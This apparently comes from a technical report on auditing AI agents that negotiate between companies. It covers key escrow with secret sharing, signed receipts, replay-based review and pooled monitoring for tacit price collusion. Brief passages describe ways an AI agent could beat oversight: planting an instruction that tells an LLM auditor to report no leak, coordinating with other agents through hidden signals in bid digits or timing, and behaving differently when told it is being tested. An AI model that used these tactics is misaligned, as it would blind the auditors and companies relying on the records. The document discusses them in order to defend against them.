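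Paraphrasing is less of a problem for strict labels than for a text search. If the agent writes that finance "would be comfortable with a round number just above nineteen", a search for "20,000" finds nothing. But the sentence came from a context that contained the limit, so it has the limit's label and needs a release. The auditor will find the release in the log and can judge what the sentence gave away. This advantage disappears if the operator loosens labels by estimating what influenced a message, because such estimates tend to miss reworded secrets.

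A series of releases can leak information even when each one follows the rules. Offers of $15,000, $18,000, $19,500 and then $19,900 would each comply with the manufacturer's rule, but together they would point to a limit of about $20,000, just as the insurance buyer's pattern of concessions could reveal her budget. An auditor who checks releases one at a time would approve all four, so the log has to show everything sent to the same counterparty, in order.

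## Escrow and the conditions for opening sealed messages

In escrow, third parties hold the means to open sealed data and may use it only under conditions set in advance. The manufacturer and the supplier could seal the full records of the pump sale and give outsiders a key to use only if there is a dispute. Without a dispute, nobody would read either side's price limit.

An escrow holder has no stake in the messages and has agreed in advance when to open them. Encrypting messages and keeping the key is not escrow. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls and encrypts the stored messages, arguments and results under a master key that the gateway holds. This protects the data from someone who steals the database, but whoever controls the gateway and its key can read everything at any time. OpenAI likewise holds the only key to Codex's encrypted tasks.

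The escrow holder doesn't need to store any messages. Software usually encrypts each message with its own random key, then encrypts one copy of that key for the recipient and another for the escrow holder, and stores both copies with the message. To open one message, the owner of the log sends the escrow holder's copy to the holder, who decrypts it to recover the key for that message alone.

Published proposals to escrow messages between agents are rare. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, warn that complete logs make valuable targets. They suggest encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and managing how long data is kept, but they don't suggest giving keys to third parties to hold. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a closer precedent, an earlier system that encrypts a copy of all wiretapped data so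 that only courts and other auditors can open it. Most evidence on escrow therefore concerns governments and telephones, and only part of it applies to agents.

### Splitting a key among three holders

A single holder of the key might take a bribe, suffer a break-in or lose it. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, reduces all three risks. It splits a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can recover the key and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

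Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The calculation works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The software draws a straight line that has the value 7 at x = 0. It picks the slope at random, here 3, and gives each holder one point on the line 7 + 3x:

| Holder | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
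| Accounting firm | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Trade association | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Arbitration body | 3 | 16 | 5 |

Two points fix a line, so any two holders can work back to its value at x = 0:

- **Firm and association:** The slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7.
- **Firm and arbitration body:** The value changes by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps. The slope is again 3, and 10 − 3 = 7.
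- **Association and arbitration body:** The slope is 5 − 2 = 3. Going back two steps from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

On its own, the accounting firm knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on up to a key of 10 and a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the software chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the firm has. Real systems do the same with a prime number of about 78 digits in place of 11. To require three shares instead of two, they replace the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

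If any two of three shares can open the record, it survives the loss of one share, and a thief has to corrupt two holders. The choice of holders matters as much as the number. If the manufacturer, the supplier and an accounting firm each held a share, the manufacturer would need only the firm's help to read the supplier's $14,000 limit. Giving the shares to three outsiders is safer, and it also keeps either company from blocking an opening by withholding a share.

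Splitting a key also has a weakness, because whoever combines the shares to open a message gets the whole key. The companies should therefore use a separate key for each sale. Some encryption methods avoid the problem by letting each holder partly decrypt a message with its own share. Combining the partial results opens the message without anyone assembling the key.

### Proving that a sealed message will open

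The holders can't help if the ciphertext contains nonsense. A manufacturer that expected trouble could seal random characters instead of its limit, and nobody would notice until the dispute. Verifiable encryption prevents this by proving, before anyone accepts a sealed message, that the holders will be able to open it.

For an ordinary offer, the proof is simple because the supplier may read the message anyway. The buyer's harness sends the supplier the random values it used to make the escrow copy. The supplier's harness repeats the encryption with those values and refuses the offer if the result differs from the escrow copy.

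The buyer's limit needs a cleverer proof, since the supplier must not see it. Suppose the buyer's log contains a Pedersen commitment to the limit, C = gᵐ·hʳ, where m is the limit and r is a random number. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, which makes the following check possible:

1. The manufacturer splits m into two random-looking numbers that add up to m, and does the same with r. (The sums wrap around at a very large number, as they did at 11 in the earlier example.)
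2. It publishes a commitment to each part and encrypts each part for the escrow holders. The supplier checks that the two commitments multiply to C.
3. The supplier picks one part at random, and the manufacturer reveals it with the random values used to encrypt it.
4. The supplier repeats that encryption and checks the revealed part against its commitment.

One part by itself is a random number, so the supplier learns nothing about the limit. If either ciphertext is invalid, the supplier has at least an even chance of picking an invalid one. The two companies repeat the exchange with fresh random numbers, say 40 times. The holders can recover the limit from any round in which both ciphertexts were valid, so a dishonest manufacturer has to cheat in all 40 rounds. Its chance of escaping detection is at most one in 2⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion.

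Frankle and colleagues use a weaker proof, which shows that whoever made a commitment knows its contents and so could open it. That is enough for a court, which can order the person to open it, but not for a supplier whose customer may refuse or go bankrupt.

### The Clipper chip

The best-known attempt at escrow is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 for encrypted telephones. Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that two chips had to exchange a data field before they could communicate. This field contained a copy of the key for that call, encrypted with another key that the government held, so police with a warrant could decrypt the call. The government split each chip's key between two agencies, but these were hardly independent of the police because they belonged to the same government.

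The National Security Agency, probably the most skilled code-making organisation in the world, designed the system, but researchers found several technical flaws in it. The US standards agency, NIST (1994), responded to one finding by insisting that the technology met its basic objective and that its use was strictly voluntary. But a voluntary system could not help the police much, because a suspect could use another encryption product, and by 1997 there were more than 800 worldwide.

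The government then proposed that private companies hold the keys. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) attributes the government's decision to give up in 2000 partly to pressure from the booming internet industry and resistance from the European Union. Users had little reason to want escrow, which exposed them to new risks so that someone else could listen. The two companies in the pump sale have more reason to want it, because either may one day need the record.

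### Which objections apply to agents

*Keys Under Doormats* was the second report against government escrow by largely the same group of experts. The first was *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). Its argument still applies to agents' messages, which have no privacy of their own to protect, because it is based on security and cost and deliberately leaves political and social questions aside. Agents' messages also carry their principals' secrets, and a thief who learns the $14,000 limit does the same harm whether a person or a program wrote it down.

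The experts' technical case depends on what governments wanted from escrow, and those requirements apply to agents to different degrees:

| Premise about government escrow | Does it hold for agents' records? |
|---|---|
| Users must not find out that someone has opened their data | No, both companies can receive notice |
| Holders must respond within two hours, day or night | Rarely, since most audits can wait for days |
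| Nearly everyone must use escrow | No, two companies can adopt it by contract |
| Holders must keep keys safe for a long time | Yes |
| Holders become valuable targets | Yes, but less so if each serves few companies |
| Holders must satisfy several governments | Partly, if the companies are in different countries |

The most important premise in the argument against government escrow is that access must be fast. Abelson and colleagues argued in 1997 that secret sharing would not make government escrow safe, because the dangers came from the access requirements and not from any particular design. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues added that security engineers would normally split such valuable keys or store them offline, but that police demands for rapid access made both impractical. An arbitrator investigating a sale from last spring can wait for two holders to fetch their key shares from a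 safe. If an agent is still overspending, its operator needs to stop it at once, but the harness can do that without opening sealed messages.

Keeping access secret from the key's owner removes another safeguard, the owner's vigilance, which the 1997 report calls the first line of defence. If the holders must notify both companies before opening anything, the supplier can object to a request that covers more than the disputed sale.

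Many messaging systems delete each key right after use, so a later break-in exposes no earlier messages. This property is called forward secrecy. Escrow removes it by relying on long-lived keys, but any other record that an auditor can read a year later removes it too. The companies give up forward secrecy when they decide to keep readable evidence, and escrow only determines who guards that evidence.

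Past abuses of telephone interception support the premise about valuable targets. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the lawful-access system in a Vodafone switch. At Telecom Italia, insiders apparently helped to wiretap about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. *Keys Under Doormats* also reports that the National Security Agency found security problems in every switch submitted to it for testing that had built-in wiretapping. None of these systems relied on split keys stored offline, so they are better evidence against permanent, secret access than against escrow in general, but they do show that a large interception system attracts capable attackers. A major provider would recreate much of the danger if it made escrow the default for all its customers' agents and always used the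 same three holders.

Contracts can't fully settle who may demand access. If two of the three holders are in the same country, its courts may be able to force them to open a record, whatever the companies agreed. Placing the holders in different countries makes this harder, but it also slows legitimate openings.

The 1997 report's rule that signing keys should never be put in escrow applies unchanged to agents. A company that loses a signing key can revoke it and issue a new one. An escrow holder with a copy of the buyer's signing key could forge an acceptance at $20,500, and the record would then be worthless as evidence.

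Escrow might also resolve the dispute over Codex. OpenAI could place the key to each encrypted task in escrow with independent holders, who would open the tasks from a particular run when something went wrong. A rival that wanted thousands of tasks as training material would gain little from a few openings a year. Escrow would help investigators much more than developers, who still couldn't read tasks during everyday debugging.

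### Making every opening leave a trace

Holders who can open records in secret can also abuse that power in secret. American courts have a similar problem with electronic surveillance. A judge may order a technology company to hand over a suspect's data, and may seal the order so that the suspect doesn't find out. According to Judge Stephen Smith, whose work inspired Frankle and colleagues, courts forget many sealed orders, and supposedly temporary secrecy becomes permanent. The researchers' design lets the public check the process without reading the orders:

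1. The judge posts a commitment to the order on a public append-only ledger, along with the date when the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to their request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request fits a judge's order.
3. The company checks the request against the ledger before it hands anything over. It then posts a commitment to the data, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.
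4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the order and can compare it with the commitment.

The proof in the second step normally reveals which order the police relied on. If that reveals too much, the police can prove only that the request fits one of the orders from, say, the past month.

In the pump sale, an arbitrator would replace the judge, and the three holders would replace the company. Each holder would release its share only after finding a commitment to the arbitrator's decision in a shared log and checking that the decision covers this sale. The arbitrator could tell both companies about the decision immediately, since there is no suspect to keep it from. The commitment would still hide the details of the dispute from competitors who read the same log.

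A ledger cannot force people to record what they do. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that police and a company acting together could post nothing. They rely on the judge to notice the missing entry when the data is used as evidence in court. This safeguard is weaker for price limits. Two dishonest holders could open the record privately and sell the $14,000 figure to the manufacturer, which could profit from it for years without showing it to a court. The companies can reduce the risk by choosing holders with little in common, or by storing the shares in hardware that works only when it receives proof of a log entry.

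Published totals can expose abuse that isn't visible in any single entry. In Frankle and colleagues' design, each judge splits a figure, such as the number of orders sent to Google, into twelve shares, one for each of twelve regional appeals courts. The courts then calculate the national total together, and none of them learns an individual judge's figure unless all twelve collude or suffer break-ins. In a simulation on one computer, the courts' part of the system took less than 20 seconds to add up figures from 1,000 judges. Escrow holders could use the same method to publish the number of records they open each quarter. If the total jumped from 10 to 400, their customers would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

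The simulation shows that the calculations are practical, but it does not show that courts would use the system or post honestly. In 2018, MIT News reported that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges, but Judge Smith still called the design a proof of concept.

### An auditor that releases only a verdict

Even if the companies agree to release only a short verdict, a human arbitrator who investigates a leak will learn both limits. An automated auditor could read the records instead, on an isolated machine that erases them afterwards.

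Some questions can be answered without a separate auditor. In *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025), agents exchange messages through MCP as usual, and after the session an agent produces a zero-knowledge proof about the messages it has collected. Such a proof could show that every acceptance in those messages was within the committed limit. But the audited agent supplies the messages for its own proof, so the proof can't reveal a message the agent left out. The agent also clears its message buffer when the session closes, so nobody can answer a different question later unless someone has kept another copy.

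A formula can test a price much more easily than a hint about the budget. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about permissions, whose meaning often can't be reduced to a range of numbers. The automated auditor would therefore have to be a language model. But in Dai and colleagues' tests, models that read agents' records missed many careful forgeries. An agent could also plant a sentence in its messages that instructs the auditor to report no leak.

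A verdict given without reasons also leaves the losing company with no reasoning to challenge. Escrow can make an appeal possible. The original records stay sealed after the verdict, and if either company has good grounds to object, the escrow holders open them for a human arbitrator. Most disputes might then end without anyone reading the records.

Someone who sees only the auditor's verdicts can still learn a secret completely by asking repeated questions. Suppose the supplier knows that the buyer's limit is a whole-dollar amount from $10,001 to $30,000, and may ask the auditor whether the limit is above any figure it chooses. It can halve the range with each question. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 values, so they are enough to find one value among 20,000. If the auditor can give three different verdicts, ten well-chosen questions could be enough.

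A real supplier would probably need even fewer. After selling the pumps for $19,000, it might guess that the limit is a multiple of $500 between $19,000 and $22,500. It could then find the limit among those eight values with three yes-or-no questions.

The auditor should therefore answer only questions from a short list that both companies approved before the talks, and only about things that happened. It may say whether the agent exceeded its authority in this sale, but not whether a price of $19,500 would have been acceptable. The number of questions has to be capped for each secret rather than for each person asking, or the supplier could get friendly firms to ask more. The count should also carry over to later sales if the agent's price limit stays the same. Once the cap is reached, the auditor has to refuse every further question, because refusing only the revealing ones would itself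 reveal information.

Every question and answer should go into an append-only log that both companies can read. The manufacturer could then see that a series of questions was narrowing the range around $20,000 and object before the supplier worked out the figure.

### How long the seal lasts

Splitting the key among three holders doesn't protect a sealed message from an attacker who can break the encryption without the key. An attacker can copy the ciphertext now and wait for better methods, so the message is safe only if its encryption holds for as long as its contents are valuable.

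This concern became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. But both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Google and four other companies also signed, urges everyone else to speed up too.

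The two companies have not named the weak algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which stored messages are at risk. Escrow calls for particular caution because it typically uses a public-key method to lock each message's key for the holders, and the new standards replace public-key methods. *MAGIQ* (2026), a system for governing groups of agents, already assumes post-quantum encryption for messages in transit. The stored copies need equally strong protection for much longer.

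A company can re-encrypt its own stored records with a newer method, but not a copy that somebody has already taken. This is another reason to keep sealed messages out of public logs. The newer methods may also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, although no production system was affected. For keys, a sensible precaution is to combine an established method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both.

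How much protection a record needs depends on what it contains. The $20,000 limit may be useless to the supplier after three years of rising prices, while a patient's diagnosis can remain sensitive for life. If two of the three holders destroy their shares, nobody can recover the key, but someone who copied the ciphertext years earlier can still read the message if they have since learned to break the encryption. So a hospital would do better to replace the diagnosis with a placeholder before sealing the message, and to keep the lookup table on its own machines.

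## Records that span several organisations

When a manufacturer's agent deals with a supplier's agent, each company can log, inspect and stop only its own agent. To follow events across both companies, an auditor has to join their separate records. This is harder than auditing one company's agents, but it has the advantage that each company can contradict the other's account.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

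| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | Manufacturer's main agent and its subagents | Knowing where each agent came from |
| Federated | Several organisations under shared rules | Buyer's and supplier's agents under a supply contract | The shared rules and whoever enforces them |
| Open | No common authority | Buyer's agent and an unknown supplier's agent found online | Whatever the agent can verify, if anything |

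A company can change tiers without noticing. For example, a supplier that built its sales agent for human customers leaves the singular tier as soon as a customer sends an agent instead.

### Signed segments and receipts

Suppose the pumps arrive three weeks late. The manufacturer's log shows that its agent ordered them for 1 March, and the supplier's log shows that its agent agreed to that date. But the manufacturer meant the day the pumps would arrive, while the supplier meant the day it would send them. Reid and colleagues warn that a field such as "deadline" can mean different things to two companies even if both use the same message format. Each log may be accurate, but an auditor couldn't tell from either one what went wrong.

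Reid and colleagues call the general problem a broken attribution chain. Each company's records stop at its own boundary, and nobody can connect them. They propose a shared identity system that links every agent to a principal that any counterparty can check, and a shared log that reveals tampering by any participant. Each participant would also sign the segment of the record that covers its own agents' actions. Reid and colleagues add that a signature proves only that the signer has committed to the record's accuracy, not that an action happened.

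Messages are easier to verify than internal actions, because both companies handle them. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system for computers whose owners may not trust each other, has each side sign what it sends and acknowledge what it receives. The buyer's offer of $17,000 would travel like this:

1. The buyer's harness adds the offer to its hash-chained log as entry 4.
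2. It sends the offer with the hash of entry 3, and signs the number and hash of entry 4.
3. The supplier's harness recomputes the hash of entry 4 from the offer and checks the signature. It rejects the offer if either is wrong.
4. The supplier's harness logs the offer as received and returns a receipt, with a signature on the number and hash of its own new entry.

Each company now holds a signed statement from the other about the other's log. If the manufacturer later deletes the offer, the supplier can show a signature that no longer matches the manufacturer's log. If the supplier denies receiving the offer, the manufacturer can show the receipt. Neither can invent a message from the other, because the message would need the other's signature.

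To keep limits secret, the harness has to replace PeerReview's plain hashes with commitments for the entries that the supplier may not read. The buyer's first message to the supplier is entry 2, which would otherwise carry the hash of entry 1, which sets the $20,000 limit. The supplier could then find the limit by hashing guesses until one matched.

A recipient can also gain an advantage by withholding a receipt. Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepts a price of $19,000, and the supplier doesn't acknowledge the acceptance because it expects prices to rise. The supplier has a signed acceptance, but the manufacturer can't prove that it arrived. The contract could solve this by making an acceptance binding once a neutral service has delivered it, even if the supplier sends no receipt.

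Receipts prove which words arrived, but not that both sides understood them the same way. Reid and colleagues suggest that each agent also state the agreed terms in a structured form before committing, using definitions from the companies' contract. Software could then stop the order if one agent gave 1 March as the arrival date and the other gave it as the dispatch date.

### How PeerReview finds a faulty machine

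PeerReview assigns several other machines to check each machine's log. Haeberlen and colleagues call these machines witnesses, but "reviewers" is a clearer name because, unlike the witnesses of a transparency log, they read the logs.

The reviewers first check that a machine keeps only one log. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server with ten units of storage that grants eight to one customer and five to another at the same time. Each customer sees a proper reply, and the server could keep a separate log for each. To prevent this, both customers forward the server's signed statements to its reviewers, who demand every entry between the lowest-numbered statement and the highest. A server that kept two logs can't join them into one that contains all the signed hashes.

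Next, the reviewers replay the log by starting their own copy of the program from a saved state, giving it the logged inputs and comparing its outputs with the logged ones. A copy of the server's program would refuse to grant the last five units because only two were left. The logged output differs, so the server is faulty, and anyone can repeat the check from the signed log.

A machine may also refuse to answer. The reviewers can't tell whether a silent machine is dishonest or slow, so they mark it as suspected, but not proven, dishonest until it responds. Other machines can refuse to deal with it in the meantime.

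Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on file storage, email and video streaming. In one test, three faulty email machines falsely indicated that they did not hold a stored item, and PeerReview exposed each one after its first false response. Signing and checking added only about 1.5 milliseconds per request, but reviewing used more resources. When each file server had two reviewers, the servers handled about a third of their normal load because each also had to replay the work of two others. With five reviewers per machine, email traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

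The guarantee holds only if the machine under review or at least one of its reviewers is honest. If all of them are dishonest, PeerReview can miss a fault, but it never exposes an honest machine as faulty.

### Why a language model is hard to replay

Replay proves a fault only if the program is deterministic, meaning the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs. Many ordinary programs can be made deterministic with some work. Haeberlen and colleagues log the time of each event and save the starting value of any random-number generator. They also had to change 467 lines of a file system because it chose storage locations at random.

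A mismatch between a replay and the original run doesn't prove that the operator tampered with anything. A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so an honest agent might offer $17,000 in the original run and $17,200 in the replay. Saving the random starting value may not be enough to prevent this, because rounding on a provider's shared servers can vary slightly with the other requests being processed. That can change a word, which can alter everything after it. The provider also controls the hardware and may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

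Existing security guidance offers little help. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks on nine kinds of risk, and the average score was lowest for non-determinism. The researchers used a generative model to draw up the list of threats, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

As a practical compromise, the reviewer can treat the model's reply as an input and replay only the harness, which is ordinary code. The reviewer gives a copy of the harness the logged reply "accept $19,000" and checks that it compares the price with the limit and then sends exactly that acceptance. This can expose a harness that skipped the check or altered the message, but it can't show that the model produced the reply. For that, the reviewer needs the provider's own copy of the reply or the provider's signature on it.

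The reviewer can also test the log against fixed rules instead of using replay, an option that Haeberlen and colleagues suggest for systems with a formal specification. This works for a rule such as "Never accept a price above the limit in force", but neither method can establish whether an agent obeyed an instruction such as "Negotiate competently".

A review also lets other machines inspect everything in the reviewed part of a system, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving out any part that handles keys or readable private data. In their email test, they reviewed the storage network but not the part that encrypted the messages. The manufacturer can't leave out its limit, because the reviewer has to replay the limit check. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest business partners as reviewers for some systems, but here the supplier would see the limit, so a neutral firm would have to review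 the manufacturer's harness.

### When the counterparty is a real second writer

In *Hearsay*, comparing a harness's record with a separately written one exposed nearly every alteration. In the pump sale, the supplier can provide this second record of the negotiation if it runs its own harness, holds its own signing key and would lose something by helping the manufacturer falsify the record. The two companies normally meet these conditions, because a false price that favours one costs the other money.

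The supplier can vouch only for what the two companies exchanged. It doesn't know which limit the manufacturer set or whether the harness checked it. Even if the buyer's agent relied on an outdated limit, both companies' message logs would still match.

The check fails if both sides want to hide the same thing. Suppose an employee of the manufacturer arranges for its agent to overpay by $2,000 in return for a private payment from the supplier. The two companies' systems could delete the message that mentions the payment and sign the remaining messages again so that the signatures match. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that PeerReview can't expose a fault that only dishonest machines observed, but they consider such faults of little practical relevance because the honest machines observe only correct behaviour. That is reasonable for a file server, but here the manufacturer's shareholders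 would lose $2,000 even though they run none of the machines. Posting the hashes to a shared log during the talks would at least stop the two sides from rewriting the exchange later.

Common ownership has the same effect without a conspiracy. Two subsidiaries of one group may trade at a price chosen to reduce the group's tax, and neither has a reason to contradict the other. Two unrelated companies can also hire the same firm to run their agents. That firm then writes both logs and may hold both keys, so neither log is an independent check on the other. Even separate operators may use the same harness, and a fault in it could drop the same attachment from both records.

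Counting agents is no safeguard either, because one person may control many of them. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people. Before treating two agents as independent, an auditor needs to know who owns them, runs them and holds their keys.

A contract or a marketplace can require this information, but nobody can require it in the open tier. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but agents that people run themselves have no comparable issuer. An agent with a bad record can come back under a new name. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free certificates automatically, but no organisation has taken on that role for agents.

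### A dispute over a leaked limit

Suppose the supplier's agent asked for $21,000, came down to $19,900 and then rejected every lower offer until the buyer's agent accepted. The manufacturer suspects the supplier had learned of the $20,000 limit. The supplier insists its agent bargained well. The contract names a neutral auditor for such disputes.

The auditor starts with the messages between the agents and uses the receipts to check whether either company has left one out. The manufacturer also reveals the log entry containing the limit only to the auditor, so that the auditor can recognise hints about it.

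The buyer's agent may have leaked the limit another way, such as by uploading a budget file to a shared ordering site or telling a third company's agent. The manufacturer therefore has to show the auditor everything its agent sent outside the company after receiving the limit. The supplier doesn't need to see any of it.

Finally, the auditor examines what the supplier's agent had in its context when it named $19,900, and any change to its instructions during the talks. If an employee of the manufacturer revealed the limit by telephone, the supplier's log may contain only a new instruction to hold out for $19,900. That wouldn't prove a leak, but the auditor could ask the manager who gave the instruction where the figure came from.

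The supplier wants to keep its own $14,000 limit sealed. It can do so if it logged that entry before the manufacturer set the $20,000 limit, because an entry can't contain a figure that didn't exist yet. A shared log or another outside timestamp has to establish the order of the two entries. The auditor must open every later entry that the agent could read, or the supplier could hide the leaked figure in one it kept sealed.

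| Material | Who discloses it to the auditor | What can stay sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between the agents, with receipts | Both companies | Nothing |
| The $20,000 limit | Manufacturer | How the manufacturer arrived at it |
| Other messages the buyer's agent sent outside the company | Manufacturer | Messages from before the agent received the limit |
| Context and instructions of the supplier's agent | Supplier | Entries older than the $20,000 limit |
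| Records of unrelated sales | Neither, unless an agent drew on them | Everything |

The companies have to agree to these disclosures before the sale, because a company with something to hide would refuse afterwards. Reid and colleagues recommend a contract that names the arbitrators and the standard of evidence. The contract could also treat silence as PeerReview does, so that a company's refusal to open an entry it has signed for counts against it in arbitration.

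The auditor can reach a firm conclusion about the messages, because two opposed companies recorded them. The conclusion about the supplier's context is weaker, because only the supplier's harness recorded it. The harness could have left out a leaked figure, so finding nothing doesn't clear the supplier. Copies from the supplier's model provider would strengthen the evidence. Without them, the auditor may be able to conclude only that no message leaked the limit, and not whether it leaked another way. The supplier's agent may also have inferred the limit from the buyer's offers, in which case it did nothing wrong.

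If the verdict is that the limit leaked, the supplier learns that its figure was right, so the manufacturer should set a new limit before negotiating with that supplier again.

### High prices without any message

Agents can also do harm that doesn't appear in any message. Suppose four suppliers' agents sell similar pumps and watch each other's prices. Each learns that when it cuts its price, the others match the cut within minutes, so it gains no customers and earns less per pump. All four keep asking for $19,000, although competition would have brought the price down to $15,000. Economists call this tacit collusion. An auditor could read complete, accurate and signed logs from all four suppliers and find only ordinary pricing decisions.

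The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the software raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

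*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the accepted version by two of the study's researchers, reports that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% overall. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all stations adopted, compared with markets where none did. Reid and colleagues give roughly 36% for the same markets. In earlier drafts, Assad and co-authors first reported 28% for markets with two stations, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported about 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre. In all versions, margins rose where every competitor adopted.

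The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred it from prices. In the accepted version of the paper, they looked for sudden changes in four measures of each station's pricing, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test. Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers used the share of adopters within each station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

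The timing suggests that the programs learned to avoid competing. In the 2021 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the programs. Stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. However, Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively.

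Another explanation is that competing stations bought the same program. Harrington (2024) reports that German stations widely adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. If one program sets the prices of both competitors, or passes data between them, an auditor should examine the developer's records, which may contain evidence of this. The study can't distinguish these cases because it lacks data on which software each station used.

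Pricing software doesn't always raise prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers cut their prices by 16.93% after adopting automatic repricing tools. Developers then added a "resetting" strategy, which regularly raises a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow, and prices did rise as a result. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that algorithms can even coordinate on lower prices where searching takes shoppers a lot of effort. None of this software was a language model negotiating in words, but Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which agents built on language models also settled on high prices.

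Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring an agent's written reasoning, which might reveal that the agent has stopped competing. But they warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor flags, because the agents may learn to coordinate in less visible ways. For instance, agents could signal through the exact amounts or timing of their bids, and an auditor might not suspect that the last two digits of a $17,013 offer meant anything.

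### What pooled monitoring could detect

To find coordination without messages, someone has to compare many companies' behaviour. Reid and colleagues propose that a marketplace monitor all participants for price changes that move together, bids that reinforce each other and similar reactions to supply or demand. It could then suspend the agents involved. The more the monitor can detect, the more the companies have to reveal:

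| Warning sign | What the monitor needs | What a company reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals match every price cut within minutes | Prices and the times they changed | Its quotes, which are often private |
| Prices stay high while costs fall | Each company's costs | How low it could afford to go |
| Margins rise once all rivals use pricing software | Name, version and start date of the software | Its choice of supplier |
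| Apparent rivals have the same owner or operator | Verified identities | Its ownership and contracts |

Prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because honest competitors also raise prices together when steel becomes more expensive. To tell the difference, the monitor needs cost data, which is the information a pump supplier most wants to hide from its rivals.

Germany's petrol market shows the danger of giving pooled data to everyone. Since 2013, petrol stations there have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices on to consumer apps. The government introduced the rule partly because it feared tacit collusion. The data made the petrol study possible, but Clark and Ershov point out that the same data let pricing algorithms train on past prices and track rivals' current prices perfectly. A monitor for pump sales should therefore collect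 quotes without showing them to the sellers.

An investigator may not need to see every company's figures. The companies could split their costs and prices into secret shares, as the judges in the surveillance design did with their totals, and let several independent bodies calculate only the average margin. The average could show that margins had risen across the market, but the investigator would still have to open individual records to find out which companies were responsible.

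Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The banks all wanted to stop fraud, but sellers that profit from high prices have no such reason to help a monitor, so Reid and colleagues conclude that the marketplace's rules must make sharing compulsory. A marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may not want to find high prices either, which is an argument for having a competition authority do the monitoring. In the open tier, agents deal with each other without a marketplace, and Reid and colleagues know of no institution that could run the monitoring.

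Detection may not lead to a penalty. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that adopting pricing software independently would not break competition law in most countries, because a violation requires communication between competitors. They suggest a census of the software that petrol stations use, and tests in which an authority runs a pricing algorithm in simulated markets to see whether it punishes rivals for cutting prices. The authority can run such tests without confidential information from competitors. For agents built on language models, the authority would have to repeat each test many times, because the same agent can respond differently each time. It would also have to vary whether the agent is told that it is being tested.
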